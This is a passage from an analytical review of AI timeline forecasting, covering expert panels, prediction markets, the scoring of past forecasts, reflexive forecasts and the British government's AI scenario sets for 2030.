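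Estimates of small probabilities are also unusually sensitive to how the question is asked. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an experiment in which the institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100. People answering in percentages gave a median of 5%. When the institute asked for odds in the form "one in X" and gave the probabilities of other events as examples, the median was about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. People experienced with probabilities may be less easily swayed, but the result is a good reason not to read much into the difference between 0.38% and 0.1%.

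### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), collects forecasts from the same people about once a month and is due to run for at least three years. Murphy and colleagues chose experts whom policymakers might consult. In the first three surveys, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions.

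Each survey has five or six questions, with background data and rules for deciding the outcome. Experts can earn $2,000 a year for taking part, plus prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

The experts who agreed to join differed from those invited. Of those who joined, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 14% of invitees. Only 8% worked at leading AI laboratories, compared with 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, which barely changed the results. Reweighting can't correct for unrecorded traits, such as how excited a person was about AI before being invited.

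For quantities, panelists give a middle estimate and a range. This lets the institute separate each expert's uncertainty from the disagreement between experts, which the AI Impacts curve merges. Suppose two experts forecast the share of working hours that will involve AI in 2030. One expects 10%, the other 30%, and each has a standard deviation of 10 points. The average variance within their forecasts is 10², or 100, and the variance between their middle estimates is also 100, so uncertainty and disagreement each account for half of the total variance of 200. Across all the panel's questions of this kind, the split was 49% to 51%, so about half the variance would remain even if the experts could settle their differences.

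The eighth survey, in April and May 2026, asked when more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. The definition required a commercial system that could beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the experts' median date as 2050 and the superforecasters' as 2047.

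Those dates assume that the event happens before 2100, and both groups gave that a median probability of 80%. A typical expert's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about half of 80%, or 40%. The experts' conditional forecast gives a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, so the overall chance would reach 50% only in the late 2050s. These overall chances are approximate because they combine medians that may come from different people.

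The same survey asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. That is roughly a 35% chance that AI will be transformative, up from 32% in the first survey, in summer 2025. By the arithmetic above, the chance of AGI by 2039 is only about 20%, so the panel seems to think AI could transform society without meeting the strict AGI definition. But its answers may also be inconsistent, as those to AI Impacts were.

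Some of these forecasts already look too slow. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. GPT-6 Astra may have reached that level in September 2026, with an estimated 80% horizon of about eight hours.

LEAP's best-known result comes from a question about which of three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 panelists would later say was closest to reality. The average expert gave a 23% chance to the "rapid" scenario, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cancer cures on its own. *Introducing LEAP*, the launch post, described this as a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. But a world that fell well short of the rapid scenario could still be closer to it than to the "moderate" one, so the chance that everything in the rapid scenario comes true should be lower than 23%.

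In the ninth survey, in May and June 2026, experts estimated AI's risks under different speeds of progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. These figures are close to those from the tournament, where superforecasters gave 2% and AI experts gave 12%. The similarity could be a coincidence, but it fits the follow-up project's finding that much of the disagreement about AI's danger is about how fast AI will progress.

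### Metaculus and prediction markets

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast the answers to public questions. Forecasters earn points for accuracy, and the site publishes a combined forecast that changes as they revise their views. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A price of 30 cents then suggests a probability of about 30%.

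Tournaments and prediction markets both need resolution criteria, rules that define exactly what counts as the event. Metaculus's main AGI question requires one system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a model car from its instructions, and do well on a broad set of exam questions and on programming problems. An AI that could replace every accountant but couldn't assemble the car would not count. The combined forecast date therefore partly reflects when forecasters expect robots to be dexterous enough to assemble the car.

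An important event can fall just outside a forecasting question's criteria. In the ninth LEAP survey, experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models. The question stayed open, even though an official who wanted to know whether governments would start to intervene already had the answer.

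Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts for both a weaker and a stronger version of AGI had moved from about 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025, which implies a date around 2030. Prediction markets in early 2026 centred on the 2030s.

Market prices for events that far ahead are weak evidence, because traders must tie up their money until the outcome is known. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 19 years if AGI exists by then, and a trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A guaranteed dollar in 19 years is worth 47 cents today. If the trader thinks AGI has a 60% chance, the contract is worth 0.60 × 47, or about 28 cents. A contract that pays if AGI does not exist is worth 0.40 × 47, or 19 cents. The trader will buy the first only if its price falls below 28 cents, and the second only if the first's price rises above 81 cents. At any price in between, the trader has no reason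 to correct the market, even if sure that it is wrong. For a contract that pays in one year, the equivalent range is only 58 to 62 cents.

Traders can sell early, and a platform that pays interest on deposits narrows the range. But a bet that AGI will arrive is also less attractive because the winnings will matter less if AI makes everyone rich and will be worthless if it kills everyone. Either possibility could push the price below the true probability. Metaculus doesn't tie up forecasters' money, but a few points that might arrive in 2045 give them little reason to update old answers.

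A good general forecasting record does not remove these difficulties. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that forecast probabilities on four platforms generally matched how often events happened, but the forecasts were made hours to years ahead, not decades.

AI now competes with human forecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes July 2026 results on its own test. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals on Metaculus beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap too small to distinguish from luck. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) welcomes bots as a cheap alternative to markets, which cover few questions and attract disputes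 over resolution criteria. But he notes that researchers still need to learn how well bots do on less conventional questions. Among such questions, forecasts of AGI are some of the hardest to check, whether people or bots make them.

### The spread of views in late 2026

Several prominent people changed their forecasts in November 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had until recently thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some experts think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027.

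Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November 2026, he gave a median of 2040 for full automation. That is 14 years away, whereas Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes him as having argued for multi-decade timelines.

| Who | When asked | Event | Central date |
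|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if before 2100 | 2047 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matching the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
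| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

The LEAP forecasts are only half a year older than the last three rows, but that half-year included METR's assessment of Anthropic. The people in those rows also chose to speak publicly about AI timelines, while the institute recruited its panel from several professions. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in a 2025 survey gave a median of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task. A similar selection effect probably explains that early date. Neither side has clearly been more accurate recently. Epoch AI found that people with short and long timelines did about equally well on questions about 2025. Todd (2026) judges in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters underestimated progress over the past 18 months the most,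 while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Comparing only the central dates exaggerates some of the disagreement. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Lifland and colleagues gave 35% to 65% for a similar event, Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, which is roughly two or three times as high. A government that needs two years to build an emergency team may already have enough reason to start at Erdil's 20%, even though his median is 2040.

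## How earlier forecasts have turned out

Forecasters have made many narrow predictions about AI, and some can already be scored, unlike forecasts about 2040. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over a forecaster's questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

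### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its expert panel how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives median answers of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts said at least 81% and another quarter said at most 30%.

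On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, which he had developed with Anthropic's model Claude. According to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, the communities behind the proof-checking language Lean verified it the next day. If the answer for 2040 is therefore "yes", the experts' scores are as follows:

| Position on the panel | Forecast for 2040 | Brier score |
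|---|---|---|
| Top tenth begins at | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Top quarter begins at | 81% | 0.04 |
| Median | 60% | 0.16 |
| Bottom quarter ends at | 30% | 0.49 |
| Bottom tenth ends at | 10% | 0.81 |

These scores are provisional. Murphy and colleagues specified that the question resolves on credible reports by the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, found a solution. Help counts as substantial if most of a panel of five mathematicians agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026, the institute called the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance, but it has not awarded the prize. Its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* require a solution to have been out in a qualifying publication for two years, and to have won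 general acceptance among mathematicians, before the institute will consider it.

A delay of a few years could reverse the result for a 2027 deadline, but it hardly matters for 2040. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he gave only 2% for 2027 because of the two-year rule. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. If the question needs a formal decision under Clay's rules, he will score 0.0004 for 2027, even though AI helped prove the hypothesis more than a year before the deadline. If Clay's December statement is enough and the five mathematicians agree, he will score 0.96.

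The Riemann hypothesis may not have been the first Millennium Prize problem that AI solved. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September. Scientific American points out that the result solves the problem as the Clay Mathematics Institute wrote it, but not the one many experts had in mind, because the method relies on an outside force acting on the fluid.

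Questions on Metaculus had similar differences in wording. In late 2025, forecasters there gave a 38% chance of "yes" on *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (Metaculus, 2024) is stricter and also requires that the proof be published in a peer-reviewed journal. Its median date in mid-2026 was December 2035.

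### Why one question cannot rank forecasters

The proof does not show that 30% was a bad forecast, because an event with a 30% chance happens three times in ten. If 30% was exactly right, the expert who said 81% would get the better score on a single question 30% of the time. If each forecaster repeated their forecast on five unrelated questions, each with a true chance of 30%, the one who said 81% would have the better total score 16% of the time. With twenty such questions, that would fall to 0.5% of the time.

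Forecasting questions about AI are usually related. For example, faster progress in mathematics affects olympiad results, benchmark scores and open problems together, so a forecaster who foresaw that one change may seem to have made several separate correct predictions.

The choice of questions can also reverse the ranking. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, clearthis and Caracoa asked whether this would happen before July 2025. Forecasters gave it 1%, and it didn't happen. Someone who gave 81% to both this question and LEAP's would have an average Brier score of 0.35, worse than the 0.29 of someone who gave 30% to both.

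Early results also favour high forecasts because of when questions resolve. A question with a 2040 deadline can resolve "yes" in any year until then, but it can resolve "no" only once 2040 is over. Every such question that resolves early therefore counts in favour of forecasters who gave it a high probability, while any "no" results that would count against them arrive only after the deadline.

A score also doesn't measure whether the forecaster's reasons were sound. Some LEAP forecasters who gave low probabilities thought the problems needed conceptual breakthroughs that the current kind of AI could not make, and they now look wrong. Others relied on Clay's waiting period, or on the fact that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Many who gave high probabilities cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was perhaps a year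 and a half from solving one of the problems, which journalists later identified as Navier–Stokes. His timing was nearly right, but OpenAI solved it instead.

### Predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts, and predictions that had already failed were similar to those still open. This suggests that experts and non-experts alike tended to put human-level AI about two decades away, whatever year they made the prediction.

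The old record of predictions about human-level AI is weaker evidence that forecasters are too optimistic. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed by then was too early, while predictions that are too late can't be proved wrong until it arrives. The old record therefore favours pessimists for the same reason that early "yes" results favour optimists.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

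Benchmarks avoid this problem because forecasters can predict the score on a fixed date, and their prediction can turn out too high or too low. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a forecasting contest with cash prizes. One question concerned MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. The best AI model could then solve 6.9% of them. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* that the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the score was 50.3%. They had not expected a score that high until about 2025.

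The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, expecting a score of 57% when the result was 67.5%. Progress was slower than they expected on a test of whether AI can recognise images altered to fool it. Two of the four results fell outside the ranges that the forecasters thought had a 90% chance of containing them, so the ranges were probably too narrow.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 gives a larger sample. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. On three language and mathematics benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Both groups were most surprised by the olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.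 Experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%.

Across all the resolved questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but not enough to show an advantage over extending the trend. The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Even so, a forecaster who departs from a trend when forecasting two or three years ahead should have a specific reason.

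Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, mostly with short AI timelines, predicted that year's results:

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human experts' baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
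| Cybench, security competitions | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Some of those who forecast too low on Cybench had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because these would draw attention to their models' hacking ability. Better knowledge of AI would not have fixed this mistake about the companies' behaviour.

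LEAP's forecasts for 2026 have been too low again. In April and May, the median expert expected the best 80% time horizon at the end of the year to be 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the Forecasting Research Institute notes, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3 hours 6 minutes. In September, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was estimated at eight hours, more than twice the forecast. In 2025, the panel's median forecast was that AI would score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath without its hardest tier. OpenAI has since reported a score of 98% on that hardest tier, so AI has almost certainly passed the panel's figure four years early.

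### Forecasters who reviewed themselves

In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra judged her January forecast of a 24-hour time horizon too low and raised it to more than 100 hours for tasks like METR's. The January forecast had followed the long-run trend, with a small allowance in case recent progress was faster.

She may have overcorrected. Starting from about 40 hours in September, a doubling time of 3.6 months would give roughly 80 hours by the end of the year, more than three times her January estimate but below her revised one.

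In August she reviewed ten other forecasts she had made in January. For each of five kinds of activity, she had named an easier task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of 2026 and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that AI progress in mathematics was well ahead of her expectations. Several AI systems got perfect scores at that summer's olympiad, and AI agents had proved or disproved more than a dozen open questions. Video was roughly on track, and so was logistics, though she found no clear case of AI organising a child's birthday party by itself, and a wedding for 100 guests was still far off.

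Overall, she judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She noted that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI. A review in August also includes predictions that came true early but can't yet include the ones that will fail, because those still have four months to run.

### Effects in the world

Forecasts of AI's effects on the economy or public life have been both too low and too high. In the 2025 survey, the largest error was in revenue, which forecasters underestimated. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but this explains only part of the error. Revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, so even the threefold growth some expected would have brought it to only $19 billion. It grew 4.8-fold, to about $31 billion. The same forecasters overestimated by a factor of three how many Americans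 would name technology as the country's biggest problem.

They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings of its models during the year. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The medians' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to show much.

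The best-known overestimate was about driverless cars. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none. LEAP's experts may also be overestimating driverless cars, though by less. These cars provided about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. The experts' median forecast for 2027 was 7.3%, while Mayland forecast 2.2% by assuming that the share would double each year.

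Waymo, the largest operator, provides more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026). If the total number of ride-hailing trips is still what LEAP estimated for 2024, that is about 0.5% of them. To reach the experts' figure by itself, Waymo would need about seven million rides a week, and to reach Mayland's, about two million. Mayland had thought his forecast might fail if an accident turned regulators against the industry. In November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure.

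A forecaster can be roughly right about a capability and still wrong about its effect. In 2016 the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better than them at reading scans within five years. AI became good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists, whose work also includes talking to other doctors, performing procedures and taking responsibility for the diagnosis.

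### Whether the errors run in one direction

Since 2021, forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, with the largest errors in mathematics. SWE-Bench Verified and the altered-images benchmark were exceptions, so adding a fixed correction to every forecast would make some of them worse.

Forecasts of AI's effects follow a different pattern. Forecasters underestimated revenue, which can grow as fast as customers sign up for software, and overestimated the spread of driverless cars, which need vehicles, depots and permission from one city after another. Participants in the 2022 tournament were similarly too optimistic about two technologies outside AI. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen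 made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

These cases are few, but they suggest that forecasters underestimate what AI models can do and overestimate how fast anything that needs construction or official approval will follow. Governments would be safer assuming that dangerous capabilities will arrive earlier than forecast, while large changes that depend on new equipment or permits may arrive later. Software that needs neither could still spread faster than expected.

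### From the next few years to the next century

The Forecasting Research Institute used its tournament to test whether people who forecast well at short range also forecast well at long range. If they do, a government could find the most accurate people on questions about 2025 and adopt their views on 2100. The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

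The result shows that the best short-range forecasters don't share one view of the long-term risks, so relying on them would not settle the argument. It doesn't prove that short-range and long-range forecasting skill are unrelated. The researchers could compare short-range accuracy only with people's beliefs about long-term risk, since nobody knows yet whose beliefs are right. Accuracy on 38 questions is also a noisy measure of skill, and noise pushes correlations towards zero.

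The superforecasters underestimated AI progress on benchmarks, which is still some reason to doubt their low estimate of extinction risk from AI. Much of the disagreement about that risk is about how soon AI will become powerful, and the superforecasters' predictions about that have been less accurate so far. But their errors in predicting results on mathematics tests have little bearing on whether people could control a powerful AI.

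More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

People sometimes act on a forecast and so change the outcome. Scoring doesn't account for this effect, which is known as reflexivity. Moore's law is the standard example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a computer chip had been doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he revised the predicted doubling time to two years.

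Chipmakers and their suppliers came to treat Moore's law as a timetable. From the 1990s the industry published joint roadmaps that set out what each part of the supply chain had to achieve to keep up, and a company that planned for slower progress risked losing to rivals that didn't. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that sustaining the doubling of chip density came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Moore's law therefore stayed accurate for so long partly because the industry was willing to spend heavily to keep it true.

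AI trend lines could work the same way if investors who believe them pay for the data centres needed to continue the trend. The size of this effect is unknown because nobody can rerun the past decade without the forecasts.

A warning can make itself less accurate by prompting people to take precautions. Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast prompts enough precaution to lower that chance by half a point. A published forecast of *p* then makes the actual chance 0.6 − 0.5*p*. A forecaster who publishes 60% lowers the chance to 30% and will probably look alarmist. The only accurate forecast is 40%, because publishing it lowers the chance to 40%.

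In some cases no single published probability can be right. Suppose a government will act only on a forecast above 50%, and that acting cuts the chance of disaster from 70% to 10%. Any forecast above 50% is too high, and any forecast of 50% or less is too low. The forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing two conditional forecasts, 70% if the government does nothing and 10% if it acts. But the government will do only one of these, so nobody can score the other forecast.

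## Why plan from scenarios, and how a set is built

Defence planners disagree about how likely a Chinese attack on Taiwan is, but they prepare for one anyway. Sarma and colleagues argue that governments should treat AGI the same way. Planners would pick plausible, high-impact scenarios that have had too little preparation, then work out a response to each. They would not have to agree on a date for AGI first, which is useful because Sarma and colleagues rate predictions of specific dates among the least robust signals in the field.

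### The argument from defence planning

The argument assumes that important decisions will fall due before the uncertainty clears, which the record of AI forecasting supports.

It also assumes, less securely, that officials can recognise a plausible scenario without agreeing how probable it is. Britain presumably has no detailed plan for repelling a French invasion, because nobody thinks one plausible, even though it would matter a great deal. "Plausible" here means something like "more probable than some low threshold", so planners still need a rough idea of probability. But it is much easier to agree that a scenario exceeds the threshold than to agree on its probability. Even Erdil's 20% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029 is far above any threshold a defence planner would use. The argument helps less with extinction, because the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's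 follow-up project thought an AI catastrophe so unlikely that some officials would consider it implausible.

Sarma and colleagues add that planning for harder scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones. This is true when scenarios differ in degree, as a sea wall built for a three-metre surge will also hold back a two-metre one. But AI scenarios often differ in kind. An emergency team trained to deal with a dangerous system run by one American company would know who to call, but would have no one to call if the danger came from thousands of copies of a freely available model.

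Another weakness of the comparison with defence is that a plan for Taiwan mostly uses existing ships and aircraft, while a government would have to build most of its capacity for AI emergencies from scratch. The argument therefore supports having a plan but gives little guidance on how much to spend on it. The money is most likely to be wasted if AI stagnates. Sarma and colleagues accept that another AI winter is possible, but they largely assume that present trends in investment and progress will continue, and they do not develop the alternative in detail.

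Sarma and colleagues also acknowledge that some credible forecasters expected AGI within one to four years, and that if those forecasters are right, events may overtake much of the preparation the review recommends. They treat this as a reason to hurry. They put particular weight on plans that can change, because even a sound fixed investment may not be enough if AI advances faster than expected.

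### Where the method came from

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND in the 1950s, had no past nuclear wars to learn from, so he wrote accounts of how one might start and what each side might do next. He called them scenarios, a word from the film industry. The oil company Shell adopted the method in the late 1960s. Its planner Pierre Wack separated developments that were almost bound to happen from those whose outcome was uncertain. In the early 1970s his team described a future in which oil-producing countries forced up the price, as they did in 1973. This example doesn't establish whether such exercises improve decisions.

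Modern scenario sets still use Wack's distinction. British officials writing AI scenarios in 2023 treated it as nearly certain that the leading models would keep improving for a few years and that a few companies would stay at or near the front. They varied only what they thought was uncertain.

### Thirty-two futures cut to five

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) grew out of preparations for the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023. The Office consulted more than 70 experts but warned that it might have missed some evidence or perspectives because it worked quickly. It grouped 27 uncertainties into five broader ones and gave each of these two extreme outcomes for 2030.

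| Uncertainty | One extreme | The other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI improves gradually and answers requests under human oversight | An early AGI sets its own goals and acts in the physical world |
| Access | Big technology companies control AI | Start-ups and open-source developers share the field |
| Safety | Safety methods keep pace with AI | Safety methods fall behind |
| Use | AI is part of many daily activities | AI plays a smaller part in daily life |
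| Global cooperation | Countries share resources and align their rules | Countries withhold resources and their rules diverge |

Five uncertainties with two outcomes each make 2⁵, or 32, combinations. The Office compared each outcome with every other and removed combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent. Ruling out one pair of outcomes removes eight of the 32, because the other three uncertainties can combine in 2³ ways.

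A scenario can combine two outcomes that fit poorly together if the writers find a believable cause for the combination. The experts thought high capability fitted better with controlled access than with open access, because the most capable AI would probably need amounts of data and computing power that favour big companies. A strict panel could have removed all eight combinations of high capability with open access on those grounds, but the Office kept at least one, which became the scenario Unpredictable Advanced AI. In it, conflict disrupts the supply of chips, so open-source developers work on AI that needs less computing power. In the late 2020s they join several narrow systems into highly capable agents. The big companies take a few weeks to catch up, and in that time attacks and accidents do serious damage.

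Checking pairs can't guarantee that a whole scenario is consistent. The experts matched high capability with controlled access, and controlled access with high global cooperation. But they matched high capability with low cooperation, because countries might race each other to build highly capable AI. Each judgement is reasonable, yet no scenario with high capability can satisfy all three. Someone still has to judge whether each combination makes sense as a whole.

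The checks left 13 combinations, and experts voted to help pick five that were diverse and interesting enough. They did not vote on likelihood, so having very capable general AI in two of the five scenarios does not imply a 40% chance of it.

The Office left out any new action by the British government so that departments could test their own policies against each scenario. It also left out largely benign futures, because most of the experts thought that reaching one would require government action. The scenarios therefore give departments useful problems to work on but are a poor guide to what to expect, and the Office called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030.

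### The 2026 revision

The government did not publish the set until April 2025, and the Government Office for Science replaced it in June 2026. Peer reviewers had pointed out that the old set combined how widely people use AI with what it does to jobs, so the Office made job losses a sixth uncertainty. It also gave each uncertainty a scale from 1 to 5 instead of two extremes. Six uncertainties with five levels each allow 15,625 combinations, and the Office again described five of them.

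| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for access means many companies and countries compete at the frontier and anyone can afford the best AI. A high score for security means AI does what its makers intend and misuse is limited.

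Capability takes only three values, one for each trajectory. In the first, progress slows, and AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. In the second, progress continues, and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In the third, progress accelerates until AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Even the lowest value represents AI substantially more capable than the models of mid-2026.

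Two scenarios share the middle trajectory so that readers can see what matters besides AI's capabilities. In both, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks. In Augmented Growth, legal and social pressures and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most of this work. Most firms use AI to produce more, many new jobs appear and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, most firms instead automate many of the roles, and only half of the people they replace find new work. Two American companies hold nearly the whole market, so much of the profit leaves Britain. A minister planning for unemployment would learn from this pair to watch what firms do with AI as closely as what AI can do.

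The Office gives no likelihoods, which spares it an argument it could not settle and makes it harder for a department to plan only for the scenario rated most likely. But readers will supply their own likelihoods, and the Office encourages this by describing the middle trajectory as a continuation of current trends, which sounds a lot like a forecast.

Planners who use only part of a scenario set can reintroduce judgments about likelihood. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the set for its own planning but used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, on the grounds that the question for the health system was how to deploy and govern advanced AI, not whether it would exist. It extended the three scenarios to more extreme conditions and tested them in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others. This is a sensible way to look for strains on the health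 service, but by dropping the two slow scenarios, the department in effect treated them as unlikely. It also lost a useful test of how a hospital would cope if the start-up that supplied its software went bankrupt, as many AI start-ups do in Slow Burn after a market correction in 2028.

### What events had overtaken

An annex to the 2026 report matches each new scenario with the most similar old one.

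| 2023 scenario | 2026 scenario | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | AI is useful even though progress slows; adoption falls from 2 to 1 |
| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | Capability falls from 3 to 1; more benefits from open models |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption rises from 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | Safety falls from 4 to 1, cooperation from 2 to 1 |
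| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | Augmented Growth takes its place in the set |

Most of these changes came from rethinking the scenarios and had little to do with events. For example, the Office raised adoption in Transformation Economy because many firms would have to use AI before it could displace workers on a large scale, which was just as true in 2023.

AI Disappoints was clearly out of date. In that scenario, AI in 2030 still struggles with tasks that take several steps and with making high-quality video. In its successor, Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code by 2030 and outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity. In under three years, the most pessimistic scenario for AI progress had come to assume much more capable AI. AI Disappoints also depended on a collapse of investment in 2025, when delays to several well-known AI systems set off a brief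 financial crisis. Capital spending by the largest technology firms instead more than doubled between 2023 and 2025.

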